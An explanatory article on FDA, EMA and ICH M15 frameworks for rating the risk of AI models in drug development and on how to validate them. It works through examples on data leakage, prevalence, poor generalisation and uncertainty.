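The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with the agency before carrying it out. This is sensible because step 3 requires judgement. If a company rates its model as medium risk and runs a trial, but reviewers then consider the model high risk, the company may have collected the wrong data.

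Two years on, the guidance is still a draft. Mark Abdoo, an FDA associate commissioner, called it a draft in May 2026 (Abdoo's *Remarks for Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS) Annual Meeting Plenary*), and no final version appears in the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which covers 12 January to 20 October 2026. In July, the agency's drug centre added a different AI document to its plans, on software assurance in manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). Staff changes may delay the guidance further. The commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA had listed as a contact for the draft, as saying "It's unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are".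 Companies can follow the draft in the meantime.

### Drug A and the vials

The FDA illustrates the risk rating with a hypothetical Drug A (not the drug that the slide model selects patients for). Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours under observation in hospital after the dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. The company wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Participants with a low predicted risk will go home after the dose, and the rest will stay in hospital.

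Model influence is high here because the model's output alone determines who stays. Decision consequence is also high, since a participant whom the model wrongly sends home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly. Together, these make the model risk high.

In the agency's other example, a manufacturer uses an AI system to analyse images of every vial of an injectable drug, Drug B, and check how full it is. A wrong volume can lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before release. Because the AI system is not the only safeguard, its influence is low and the model risk is medium.

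The sampling did not change the consequence rating. The FDA tells companies to rate the consequence from the question alone, regardless of how they use the model, and to consider both the severity and the probability of harm. A company that wants a lower model risk therefore usually has to reduce the model's influence.

The same approach could apply to Drug A. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction, and the model correctly flags 45 of them to stay in hospital but clears the other five to go home. The company then adds a blood test six hours after the dose, before anyone leaves, that detects 80% of developing reactions. If the test's errors are independent of the model's, it will catch about four of the five, and one participant will still go home in danger. That error would be as serious as before, but the decision no longer depends on the model alone, so there is a case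 for a medium rating.

If the model and the blood test both depend on the same liver enzymes, they may well miss the same people, and the blood test would add much less protection than the arithmetic suggests. Requiring a doctor's signature is an even weaker way to reduce the model's influence. It helps only if the doctor has information the model lacks and sometimes overrules it, which is presumably why the FDA wants companies to test the human and the model together.

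### From engineering simulations to ICH M15

The FDA took the question of interest, the context of use and the risk assessment from V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. V&V 40 covers physics-based simulations of medical devices, such as calculations of whether an implant will crack under load. "V&V" stands for verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks the results against reality.

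The risk rating applies fairly easily to biological AI models because it concerns the decision rather than the model's internals. The checks are harder to adapt. An engineer can compare a simulation's equations with known laws of mechanics, but a model that learned to read tumour slides has no such laws to be compared with, so checking it depends almost entirely on the data. That is why the FDA used V&V 40 for the first three steps and filled step 4 with questions about datasets, labels and overfitting.

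A second guideline based on the standard is further along. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies write common guidelines, adopted M15 in January 2026. M15 covers "model-informed drug development", the use of computer models to combine clinical, laboratory and other data into evidence about a drug, and its list of methods includes AI and machine learning. The FDA issued its final version on 3 June, and the EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) took effect in the EU on 23 July. The FDA's AI guidance is still a draft, but both agencies now have a final guideline with nearly the same risk assessment as that draft, at least for AI models that fall under M15.

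Under M15, companies rate influence and consequence as low, medium or high. They justify each rating in a standard table, with a separate table for each question. If the two ratings differ, the one that matters more may determine the overall model risk. A company could defend a medium rating for the vials on that basis, but a reviewer could argue for high.

M15 also includes a rating called "model impact," which the FDA's draft lacks. It describes how far a company's approach departs from what regulators normally expect for the question. A model with modest influence can still have a high impact if it replaces a study that every previous applicant carried out. The EMA uses model impact for planning and early discussions, while model risk determines how demanding the evaluation should be.

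### The European risk categories

In its reflection paper, the European Medicines Agency starts with two other categories. A model has "high patient risk" if it affects patients' safety, and "high regulatory impact" if it substantially affects a regulator's decision. A model can fit one category without fitting the other. For example, a model that sets doses in a small early trial may endanger participants but have little effect on whether the drug is approved. A model that scores biopsies for the main endpoint of a late trial poses little danger to participants, but its errors could lead a regulator to approve a drug that doesn't work.

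The European Medicines Agency gives a high rating in both categories to models that affect indication (who should get a medicine) or posology (how much they should get). This is stricter than the FDA's approach in one respect. If a company adds a confirmatory blood test to its dosing model, the FDA might lower the model risk to medium, but in Europe the application still concerns dosing and stays in the top category. The European agency does consider the degree of influence in general, so assessors might well give credit for the extra test when they decide how closely to look, although the wording does not guarantee this.

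If a model used in a clinical trial is rated high in either category, assessors may request its full architecture, development and testing logs, training data and a description of how the company processed the data, unless the agency has already qualified the method for that context of use. A company that licenses a model should make sure in advance that it can provide these. The agency also has expectations about test data and prefers transparent models where they perform adequately. It warns that its requirements may in some respects exceed standard practice in data science.

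For models that guide treatment, the European Medicines Agency also asks when an update to the model amounts to a new indication or a new dose, a question the FDA's draft barely touches. If a new version of a slide model lowers the cut-off from 70 to 65, more patients qualify for the drug, even though the drug itself hasn't changed. The agency wants companies to define in advance which such changes need a regulator's evaluation first.

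### What the joint principles add

The ten principles of good AI practice that the two agencies published in January 2026 contain no risk matrix or thresholds. Abdoo listed nine of their themes: human-centric design, a risk-based approach, standards, a clear context of use, data governance, sound model development, performance assessment, life-cycle management, and clear essential information. The tenth is involving people from several disciplines. Both agencies expect to add further guidance, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

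The principles add very little on how much evidence a model needs. They are broader than the FDA's draft because they cover early research as well as trials, manufacturing and safety monitoring. Their main use is probably to give companies one vocabulary for dealing with both the FDA and the EMA. If both agencies expect a context of use and an evaluation in proportion to risk, a company can plan one set of tests and submit the results to both, although the agencies may still rate the same model differently.

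This question matters to more and more companies. The FDA's drug centre handled over 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Fakhouri later put the total since 2016 at more than 800, most of them in cancer, as reported in RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*. By May 2026 Abdoo spoke of over 1,000, but that figure also includes the centre for biological products, so the three figures aren't directly comparable. They also count every submission with an AI component, whatever the component did, so we can't tell from them how many models were choosing patients or doses.

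The EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) describes the kinds of use but gives no such totals. Besides outcome prediction, patient selection and endpoint assessment, the new topics in 2025 included finding safety biomarkers and running simulated trials. Companies mostly raised them in early, informal meetings, and less often in formal scientific advice or qualification procedures. Much of what the agency sees is therefore plans, and many of these models will not appear as evidence in an application to sell a medicine for some time.

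How much evidence a model needs depends on its context of use. For example, MesoNet and HCCnet are deep-learning models that estimate prognosis from tissue slides. Their estimates have been proposed for statistical adjustment in trials, which makes the comparison between treatment groups more precise by accounting for differences in patients' prognosis at the start. If the estimates are poor, a randomised trial loses some precision, but neither group gains an unfair advantage, because the slides date from before treatment. If the same estimates were used to decide who receives the drug, a poor model could deprive patients of a treatment that works.

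### When the model helps to define the drug

This framework is hard to apply to personalised mRNA cancer therapies. A laboratory sequences a patient's tumour and healthy tissue to find the mutations that only the tumour has. An algorithm predicts which of the resulting protein fragments the patient's immune system is most likely to recognise and attack. The manufacturer then makes a strand of mRNA that encodes those fragments. The patient's cells use it to produce the fragments, which train the immune system to recognise them. Moderna and Merck's intismeran can encode up to 34 fragments, and practically every patient gets a different product.

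For an ordinary drug, choosing a target is part of drug discovery, which the FDA excluded from its draft. Here the choice is made again for every patient and determines what goes into the vial, so it would be odd to treat it as discovery. A company would be wise to assume that the seven steps apply and to ask the FDA early. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) comes closer to covering this case by listing "de novo design of product variants" among the ways AI can individualise treatment. Its top risk rating refers to indication and posology, and the EMA does not say whether product design belongs there, though it would be hard to argue for a lower rating. In the UK, the MHRA consulted in early 2025 on draft guidance for individualised mRNA cancer immunotherapies, covering everything from product design to monitoring after approval.

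Model influence is high, because no human could pick the targets unaided and there is rarely time to test each one in the laboratory. Decision consequence is harder to rate, because it depends on whether the "wrong decision" means one target or the whole selection. One bad target out of 34 wastes about 3% of the product and probably does no harm, unless it resembles a protein in healthy tissue. But a systematic fault in the algorithm could give every patient an expensive product that does nothing while the cancer returns. The company has to choose between these definitions at step 1, when it words the question.

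The algorithm is also difficult to test. For example, it might select 34 of a tumour's 200 candidate mutations. If the laboratory finds immune cells that respond to 17 of those 34 after treatment, the positive predictive value is 17/34, or 50%. Nobody can calculate the sensitivity, because the other 166 candidates never went into the product and some of them might have worked better.

A randomised trial avoids part of this problem by testing the entire method, from sequencing to manufacture, against standard treatment. If patients do better, the regulator has evidence that the method works, even without knowing which targets were responsible. But the trial tests only the version of the algorithm that the company used at the time. If the company retrains the algorithm, future patients will receive products that the old version would not have designed, and the regulator has to judge whether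 the trial still applies to them. Freezing the algorithm avoids that problem, but it keeps patients on a method that the company may already know how to improve.

### When the model replaces an animal study

Companies normally test a drug for toxicity in animals before first giving it to human volunteers, and regulators want to reduce this testing. When it announced the joint principles, the FDA (2026) said it expected AI to reduce reliance on animal testing by better predicting toxicity and efficacy in humans. In March 2026 it issued draft guidance on "new approach methodologies", which are alternatives to animal testing such as organ-on-a-chip devices and computer models.

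Regulators already accept computer predictions in one narrow area. Manufacturing leaves traces of impurities in a drug, and some might damage DNA. Under ICH M7, another international guideline, companies can predict this from an impurity's chemical structure. They use a statistical model, which may involve machine learning, alongside a system of rules written by experts. The EMA describes the results as part of a wider body of evidence that assessors weigh. If neither method finds a warning sign, the company can usually skip the laboratory test, which uses bacteria. This is therefore a precedent for relying on a model's negative result, but only indirectly for replacing animal tests. The conditions are also favourable, because the question is specific, chemists have decades of test results, and two different kinds of method have to agree.

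Predicting whether a new drug will injure the liver, heart or kidneys is a much broader question. If a company uses a model for this alongside the usual animal studies, the model's influence is low or medium. If the company then proposes to drop the animal studies, the same model's influence rises to high because so little other evidence remains. The consequence of a mistake is still an injured volunteer. Model impact under M15 would also be high, since the company is departing from what regulators normally expect. Under the framework, a toxicity model therefore needs the most evidence when it would spare the most animals.

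Some critics will reasonably see that as a bias towards the old method. Animal studies also miss some human toxicities, and they never had to pass the seven steps. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screened 1,000 compounds, 100 of them toxic to humans, it would clear 820, of which ten (1.2%) would be toxic. Whether 1.2% is acceptable depends largely on how many toxic compounds animal studies would miss, and a fair test would compare the two methods on the same compounds. The FDA's steps allow such a comparison but don't require it.

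A cautious developer could use the model to replace one study at a time, or to choose a lower starting dose and then gather the missing evidence by monitoring volunteers. For models that inform the first human study, the European Medicines Agency may want tests on new data and an analysis plan that the company fixes in advance.

### No pass mark

The FDA doesn't specify in the draft what sensitivity, AUC or error rate is good enough. It says that performance criteria should be stricter for high-risk models than for low-risk ones, but not how much stricter. Two companies with similar models could face different standards, depending on who reviews them. A small company also can't easily budget for testing when it won't learn the required performance until it meets with the agency.

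No single accuracy threshold could fit all uses. A system that detects 90% of badly filled vials may be useful if the manufacturer also checks samples from each batch, but clinicians relying on a model that detects 90% of the people who will have a life-threatening reaction would send the other 10% home. M15 is consistent with this view. The EMA asks companies to set technical criteria in advance for each question, justify them and explain how they match the model risk. The company proposes the threshold, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

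For Drug A, one could start from the participants whom the model labels as low risk, and ask how many of them have the reaction. Suppose that the company tests the model on 300 such people and none of them does. The true rate need not be zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no reaction among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper 95% bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

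p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 300, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If 10,000 low-risk patients later took the drug at home, up to about 100 of them could have a life-threatening reaction without contradicting the test. Testing a larger group lowers the bound, and a single reaction during the test raises it considerably.

| People labelled low risk | Upper 95% bound with no reactions | Upper 95% bound with one reaction |
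|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Even if none of the 300 people a model selects as low-risk has the reaction, that may be little evidence that the model works. If 2% of all participants have the reaction, a random group of 300 would have no cases only about 0.2% of the time, so the model has evidently found people at lower risk. But if the overall rate is 0.5%, a random group would have no cases 22% of the time, so the company could have got the same result by choosing people at random.

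To run the test without endangering anyone, the company can label participants in a new trial as low or high risk, keep all of them in hospital regardless, and count the reactions in the low-risk group. It also needs to set a minimum share of participants that the model must label low risk, because a model that labels almost nobody low risk will make hardly any dangerous mistakes but be of no use. A complete proposal might require no life-threatening reactions among at least 1,000 people labelled low risk, in a trial that played no part in development, with at least 40% of participants labelled low risk. The company would need up to 2,500 participants for this, which is more than many drug trials enrol. For a rare reaction, it may be cheaper to keep monitoring patients in hospital or to add the blood test.

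These figures are only illustrative, and a regulator might want stricter ones. The FDA could have supplied its own, but it stopped both of its worked examples after step 3, arguing that the right tests depend on details that a hypothetical case can't capture. That is a fair reason for not setting a universal pass mark, but a weaker one for not showing what an acceptable plan for Drug A might look like. M15's training materials are supposed to include a completed assessment table. If the ICH puts numbers in it, companies will have at least one example to cite.

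## Does the model work on patients and laboratories it has not seen?

After a company and a regulator agree on the performance a model needs, someone has to check that the model achieves it on data its developers did not use. The same sample should get the same answer when a laboratory runs it again or uses other equipment. The model should perform as well at hospitals that played no part in its development. It should also perform well in later years, when patients, treatments and laboratory methods have changed. A model can meet one of these requirements and fail the others.

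### Repeat runs and other equipment

Suppose the slide model, with its cut-off of 70, gives scores with a standard deviation of 3 points when one slide is scanned repeatedly. A patient whose average score is 80 will almost never fall below the cut-off. A patient whose average is 72 will fall below it in about one scan in four, and would then get a different treatment. Repeatability matters most for patients near the cut-off, so a developer should report how many patients' treatment would change between scans. The correlation between two scanners can be high even when treatments change. If one scanner adds four points to every score, the correlation is still 1, but everyone who scored between 66 and 70 moves across the cut-off.

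A frozen model's answer can change depending on the computers that run it. Computers round numbers, so spreading a calculation over several processors can alter the last digits, which can change the answer when two options are almost tied. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, ran identical models on a reference set-up and on several processors. The reference set-up labelled one image as an abdominal CT scan, while a two-processor set-up labelled it as a chest X-ray. The team searched for tiny changes to each image that would make the set-ups disagree, and succeeded on 21% to 43% of inputs for image-only models and 32% to 98% for models that combine images and text. Because the team sought out disagreements, these rates don't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

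For high-risk uses, the European Medicines Agency wants developers to measure performance again after any non-trivial change to the software or hardware that supports the model. It also expects the equipment that collects the data to match specifications set in advance.

### The tests regulators ask for

Developers often estimate performance by cross-validation. They divide their data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. This uses scarce data efficiently, but all ten parts come from the same hospitals or the same trial. The FDA's draft and the European reflection paper both ask for separate test data as well, and the European Medicines Agency adds several conditions:

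- Developers should split the data early, before any processing that uses averages across patients.
- They should use the test data once, on the finished model. If the result is poor and they change the model, they need completely new test data.
- They should examine whether performance varies with calendar time.
- For uses with high patient risk or high regulatory impact, they should test the model prospectively, on newly collected data that represent its future context of use.

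Without the rule about using test data once, a developer could report a misleadingly high accuracy without cheating in the usual sense. Suppose a developer tests 20 worthless versions of a model, each no better than a coin toss, on the same 100 patients. Each version has about a 3% chance of getting at least 60 patients right. If the versions err independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 44%. The developer could then report that version's accuracy of 60% or more.

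External validation tests the finished model on patients from other hospitals, trials or periods. A prospective test can also be external, but a hospital could instead test a model on next year's patients from the same wards. Old records from a hospital abroad can test whether the model works in another place, but not whether it will work next year. A developer who wants to sell a model widely and for a long time needs both kinds of evidence.

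### How data leakage defeats the tests

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during development. It can easily happen by accident with biological data because many samples are related.

If a study has 1,000 tissue samples, five from each of 200 patients, and the developer randomly assigns 80% of the samples to training, almost every test sample will come from a patient who also has samples in the training data. The chance that a test patient's other four samples are all in the test data is only about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A model can learn to identify the patient from something irrelevant to the disease, such as inherited DNA variants, and then predict the outcome recorded for that patient in the training data. It would get excellent test results but fail on new patients. Developers can prevent this by putting all of a patient's samples in either the training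 data or the test data.

Proteins that evolved from a common ancestor often have similar sequences and do similar jobs, so randomly splitting a protein database puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. A model can then score well by matching each test protein to its closest relative in the training set. To test whether the model can handle an unfamiliar protein, developers have to group proteins by sequence similarity and put each whole group in one set or the other.

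Data processing can also leak information. If a developer rescales gene activity by the average over all samples, the test samples influence the training data. *A leakage-aware benchmark for evaluating chemical and cellular generalization* (2026) addresses this with fixed lists that assign every record to training, testing or exclusion. Its checks confirm that no test or excluded record contributed to fitting, normalisation, the choice of settings or the decision of when to stop training.

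Some leaks are harder to find. The European Medicines Agency mentions patients who appear in more than one clinical database without anyone knowing, features shared by one company's trial protocols, and a developer's general knowledge of how earlier studies turned out. With foundation models, the test samples may also come from a public collection used in pre-training. A company can't rule this out unless it can find out what data the original developer used. Prospective testing is the best protection, because data that didn't exist when the developer froze the model can't have leaked into it.

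### When the next hospital has different patients

A model can pass an honest test and still mislead doctors elsewhere, because its positive predictive value falls with prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. Here is a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at two hospitals, each with 1,000 patients:

| | Specialist centre, 30% prevalence | General hospital, 5% prevalence |
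|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 300 | 50 |
| Correct positive results | 270 | 45 |
| False positive results | 70 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 270/340 = 79% | 45/140 = 32% |

At the general hospital, two out of three positive results from the same model are wrong. If a positive result leads to a toxic treatment, the model may be acceptable at the first hospital but harmful at the second. Developers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity with the prevalence in the test data, and a new hospital should recalculate the predictive value for its own patients. In practice, sensitivity and specificity often change too, for instance when the general hospital sees earlier and less obvious disease.

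Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that always answers "no" would be right 95% of the time at the general hospital. Researchers often use balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. On this measure that program scores 50%, the same as guessing, and the model in the table scores 90% at both hospitals. The European Medicines Agency prefers measures that are insensitive to imbalance between positive and negative cases, and suggests the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts of right and wrong answers. But the coefficient still varies with prevalence. For the model in the table, it falls from 0.77 at the other hospital to 0.50 at the general hospital.

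### Antipsychotics: good results inside a trial, poor ones outside

The best-known demonstration that models can fail on new patients is *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, by Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (Science, January 2024). They used five randomised trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients who had data at the start and after four weeks. They tried to predict remission from 217 variables, including symptom ratings, psychiatric history, and blood and urine tests. Their main method was elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors, and none of the models were foundation models.

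The trials used the same symptom scale and similar procedures, which should have made prediction across them relatively easy. The team tested the models in four ways:

| How the team tested the models | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
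| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The drop from 0.72 to 0.60 is due to overfitting. The models had learned details of the training patients that don't hold for other patients. An earlier version of the work, *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018), included a model that reached 100% on its own training data. The further drop to 0.54 is more worrying, because many published models rely on cross-validation as their test. Chekroud and colleagues suggested that the patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may not have recorded the right information, or that outcomes may depend on circumstances that don't vary within one trial.

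In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that the models had too many useless inputs. They pooled 18 placebo-controlled trials, including the original five, and drew training and test patients at random so that differences between trials couldn't cause a failure. With 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient got a drug), elastic net reached a balanced accuracy of 0.58. Adding 184 columns of simulated noise lowered this to 0.54, close to what Chekroud and colleagues had found. The balanced accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell from 0.61 to 0.53 with 104 columns of noise.

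They then trained a combination of five methods on up to 4,384 patients and tested it on three trials not used in training, where its balanced accuracy was 68%. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, also trained models that worked across two trials, one of 594 patients with established schizophrenia and the other of 323 patients with a first episode of psychosis. Models trained on one trial predicted remission in the other with a balanced accuracy of 63.5% or 65.7%, depending on which trial was used for training.

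Such models can now make predictions for trials they weren't trained on, but the results are still modest. If 39% of patients go into remission and a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 68%, a prediction of remission is right 58% of the time. The three extra trials in the Hieronymus study also tested the same two drugs as the training trials, so they were a fairly easy external test.

Coutts and colleagues could predict how severe symptoms would be after three months, with correlations of at least 0.4 in the other trial. For the percentage change in symptoms, the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.2, which means the predictions explained 2% to 4% of the variation between patients. A likely reason for the difference is that people with milder symptoms at the start tend to have milder symptoms later, which a psychiatrist knows without a model. The score is therefore a prognostic biomarker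 at best, and it doesn't help anyone choose a drug.

A control group can help show whether a model predicts response to a drug or improvement in general. *Structural imaging predictors of ketamine response in treatment-resistant depression* (2026) describes a model that predicts response to ketamine from brain scans. It reached a balanced accuracy of 60.0% in patients from other sites. It did no better than chance in patients who received only saline, which is some evidence that it predicts response to ketamine specifically. But its specificity at the other sites was 53.3%, so it wrongly predicted a response for nearly half of the patients there who didn't respond.

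### Gene perturbations: the importance of a simple baseline

Researchers can use CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to raise or lower the activity of a gene and then measure how every other gene in the cell responds. They can't test every gene and every combination of genes in every type of cell, so they want models to predict the results. A reliable model would help them choose drug targets, and might eventually simulate how a patient's cells would respond to treatment.

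*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models (including scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer) and two other deep-learning models. In the first test, the models received data on the effects of activating 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and had to predict the effects of activating 62 other pairs. The baseline was a formula that adds the two genes' individual effects. If a gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells (on a logarithmic scale), 6 after activating gene A and 5.5 after activating gene B, the formula predicts 6 + 5.5 − 5 = 6.5 after activating both.

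All seven models had substantially larger errors than the formula. The formula can't predict interactions, where two genes together have an effect that their separate effects wouldn't suggest, but no model identified these interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change. In a second test, on single genes whose perturbation was not in the training data, no model consistently predicted the response better than the average across that data.

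To be fair to the models, the team asked their developers to review its code. It also gave one model, UCE, the true measured values of the perturbed genes, a possible data leak that could only have helped that model. The team acknowledged using only four datasets, all from cell lines. Others had reached similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), all at Pfizer, beat the leading deep-learning models with a simple baseline of their own.

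### The dispute over metrics

Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, replied that the negative findings were largely due to the metrics rather than the models. Mejia and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, also fault common metrics, arguing that they reward mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same prediction for every perturbation.

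In a made-up example, a perturbation changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, beyond the average effect of perturbations. Predicting the average response misses all 20 changes, for a total squared error of 20. A model that predicts those 20 genes exactly but is off by 0.2 on each of the other 980 has a total squared error of 980 × 0.2² ≈ 39. The average response therefore scores better, although it contains no information about this particular perturbation. If the score counts only the 20 affected genes, the model's error is 0 and the average's is still 20.

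*The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) reports that Miller and colleagues found support for such metrics across 14 datasets and 13 metrics. It finds that changing the metric also changed which model came first in a test on drugs with unfamiliar chemistry.

But popular metrics can also overstate how well complex models perform. Viñas Torné and colleagues (*Systema*, 2025) found that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. Perturbed cells differ from untreated ones in ways that have little to do with which gene was targeted, so a model can score highly by learning these shared differences. Better metrics therefore don't necessarily favour deep learning.

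The newest results support parts of both positions. *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models correctly predicted whether each of the 100 most affected genes would rise or fall, then subtracted the training average's score so that only knowledge about the particular target counted. In one cell line, RPE1, the best-performing method, a fairly simple regression using representations from a pre-trained protein model, gained 2.31 percentage points over the average (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18), or about two more genes out of 100. In another line, K562, it gained nothing. The team also found that two popular metrics stay the same when the gene labels are shuffled, so a model could get a perfect score on them while being wrong about which genes respond.

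*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) reports another flaw. Many models predict one average profile for each perturbation, and evaluators copy it many times to match the number of real cells. They then run a statistical test that counts each copy as an independent observation. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6, although the copies add no information. On one metric, evaluating more genes changed the winner in 86.7% of comparisons.

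Short gene lists limit the problem. With them, the best of eight methods was a random forest that used Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of gene functions. A random forest using scFoundation's representations came second, so pre-training seems to have captured something useful, but a simple predictor was enough to take advantage of it. Panagopoulos and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, so careful tuning might change the ranking.

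The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) concludes that "the jury is still out", and that seems right about which model is best. It is less uncertain that, for treatment decisions, an accuracy figure means little until we know what a simple method would have scored on the same patients. For a model that reads tumour slides, the simple method might use age, tumour stage and grade. Noll-Walker and Chen want predictors of drug response to be compared with existing molecular signatures and checked across sequencing platforms and cancer subtypes.

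### Slide models that recognise the hospital

Images of tissue slides differ between laboratories because laboratories cut sections to different thicknesses and use different stain batches and scanners. Pathologists learn to ignore these differences, but a model may use them if they help with its task in the training data.

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 500 patients. The first treats more advanced cancers, and 350 of its patients die within five years, compared with 100 at the second. A model that detects only which hospital a patient came from, and predicts death for everyone at the first and survival for everyone at the second, has a sensitivity of 350/450, or 78%, and a specificity of 400/550, or 73%. Cross-validation wouldn't expose the problem, because both hospitals appear in every part of the data, but the model would have no basis for its predictions at a third hospital.

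*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias* (Howard et al., 2021) showed that deep-learning models could easily identify which hospital a slide came from, even after standard colour correction. The study used slides from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection to which many hospitals contributed. Patients' survival and tumour mutations also differed between hospitals, so models could exploit the signature each hospital left on its slides and appear more accurate than they were. The signature could also reveal patients' ethnicity, which makes it a fairness problem too. Howard and colleagues recommended keeping all of a hospital's patients together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

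Foundation models can have this problem too, even though developers pre-train them on slides from many sources. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten of them in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). For each model, they compared how strongly biology (the tissue or cancer type) and the medical centre influenced which images it represented as similar. Biology had the stronger influence in only one model, and only slightly. When the models misclassified a cancer, it was often because they represented the image as similar to images of other cancers from the same centre.

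Kömen and colleagues extended the work to 20 foundation models and 34 medical centres in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025). All 20 models had weaknesses, though some were much more robust than others. The team also tried to repair the models without retraining them, by standardising image colours and statistically removing differences between centres from the models' representations. These repairs considerably reduced the errors that the weaknesses caused but did not eliminate them.

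Statistical correction makes the data from different centres look alike, so if one hospital really does treat more advanced cancers, the correction can remove part of the difference that doctors care about. It also needs a batch of slides from each new hospital before the first patient there can benefit. Choosing a more robust foundation model at the start avoids some of these problems. Testing on entire hospitals that the developer left out of training measures how large the remaining problem is, but doesn't fix it.

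Models are still too rarely tested on new patients and laboratories. Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, note that performance often drops considerably on data outside the development set, and that the field lacks prospective validation based on patients' outcomes. Evidence about performance in later years is especially scarce because developers have to wait for future patients, whereas they can borrow existing slides from another hospital.

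## How sure is the model, and can its confidence be trusted?

Even a model that passes external validation will be wrong about some patients, and a doctor needs to know how likely that is for the patient being treated. The FDA's draft guidance asks drug companies to provide confidence intervals for every performance estimate and to explain how they estimated the uncertainty of the model's predictions. It suggests that repeatability studies may help. Running the same sample several times measures noise in the equipment, but a frozen model can give the same wrong answer every time.

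Testing more patients reduces uncertainty about a model's average performance, but not about whether a particular patient will respond to treatment. For a measured sensitivity of 90%, the 95% confidence interval is 83%–94% with 100 responders and about 89.4%–90.6% with 10,000. A patient with a 60% chance of responding to a drug still has a 60% chance, however many other people the developer tests.

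### Noise in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge

A model may predict a 50% chance that a tumour will respond to treatment for two different reasons. The training data may have contained thousands of similar tumours, half of which responded for reasons nobody measured. Or it may have contained almost none, in which case 50% is little more than a guess. Statisticians call noise in the data aleatoric uncertainty and gaps in what the model has learned epistemic uncertainty. More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

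Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, point out that doctors should respond differently to uncertainty caused by noisy data and uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. They have to accept noise and manage the risk, but a knowledge gap is a reason to collect more data, consult an expert or not automate the decision. Most clinical systems combine both kinds of uncertainty into one confidence score. Some also colour the uncertain regions of an image, and clinicians may then mistake a gap in the training data for a medically difficult area.

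Developers can partly separate the two with an ensemble. They train, say, five copies of a model from different random starting points and compare the predicted probabilities, p. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total variance has two parts:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across the copies

The average of p(1 − p) estimates the noise, and the variance across copies estimates the gap in knowledge. If all five copies predict 0.5, the noise is 0.25 and the knowledge gap is 0. If they predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the mean prediction is still 0.5 and the total uncertainty is still 0.25, but the noise is 0.122 and the knowledge gap is 0.128, so about half of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the copies. Monte Carlo dropout is a version that needs less computation, in which the developer randomly switches off parts of a single model and repeats the prediction.

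Neither method protects against a mistake that all the copies share. If every copy learned to rely on one hospital's stain, they may all agree at the next hospital and be wrong. Drug discovery models can similarly be overconfident about kinds of molecule or target that were not in their training data. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* recommends evaluating the two types of uncertainty separately, on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

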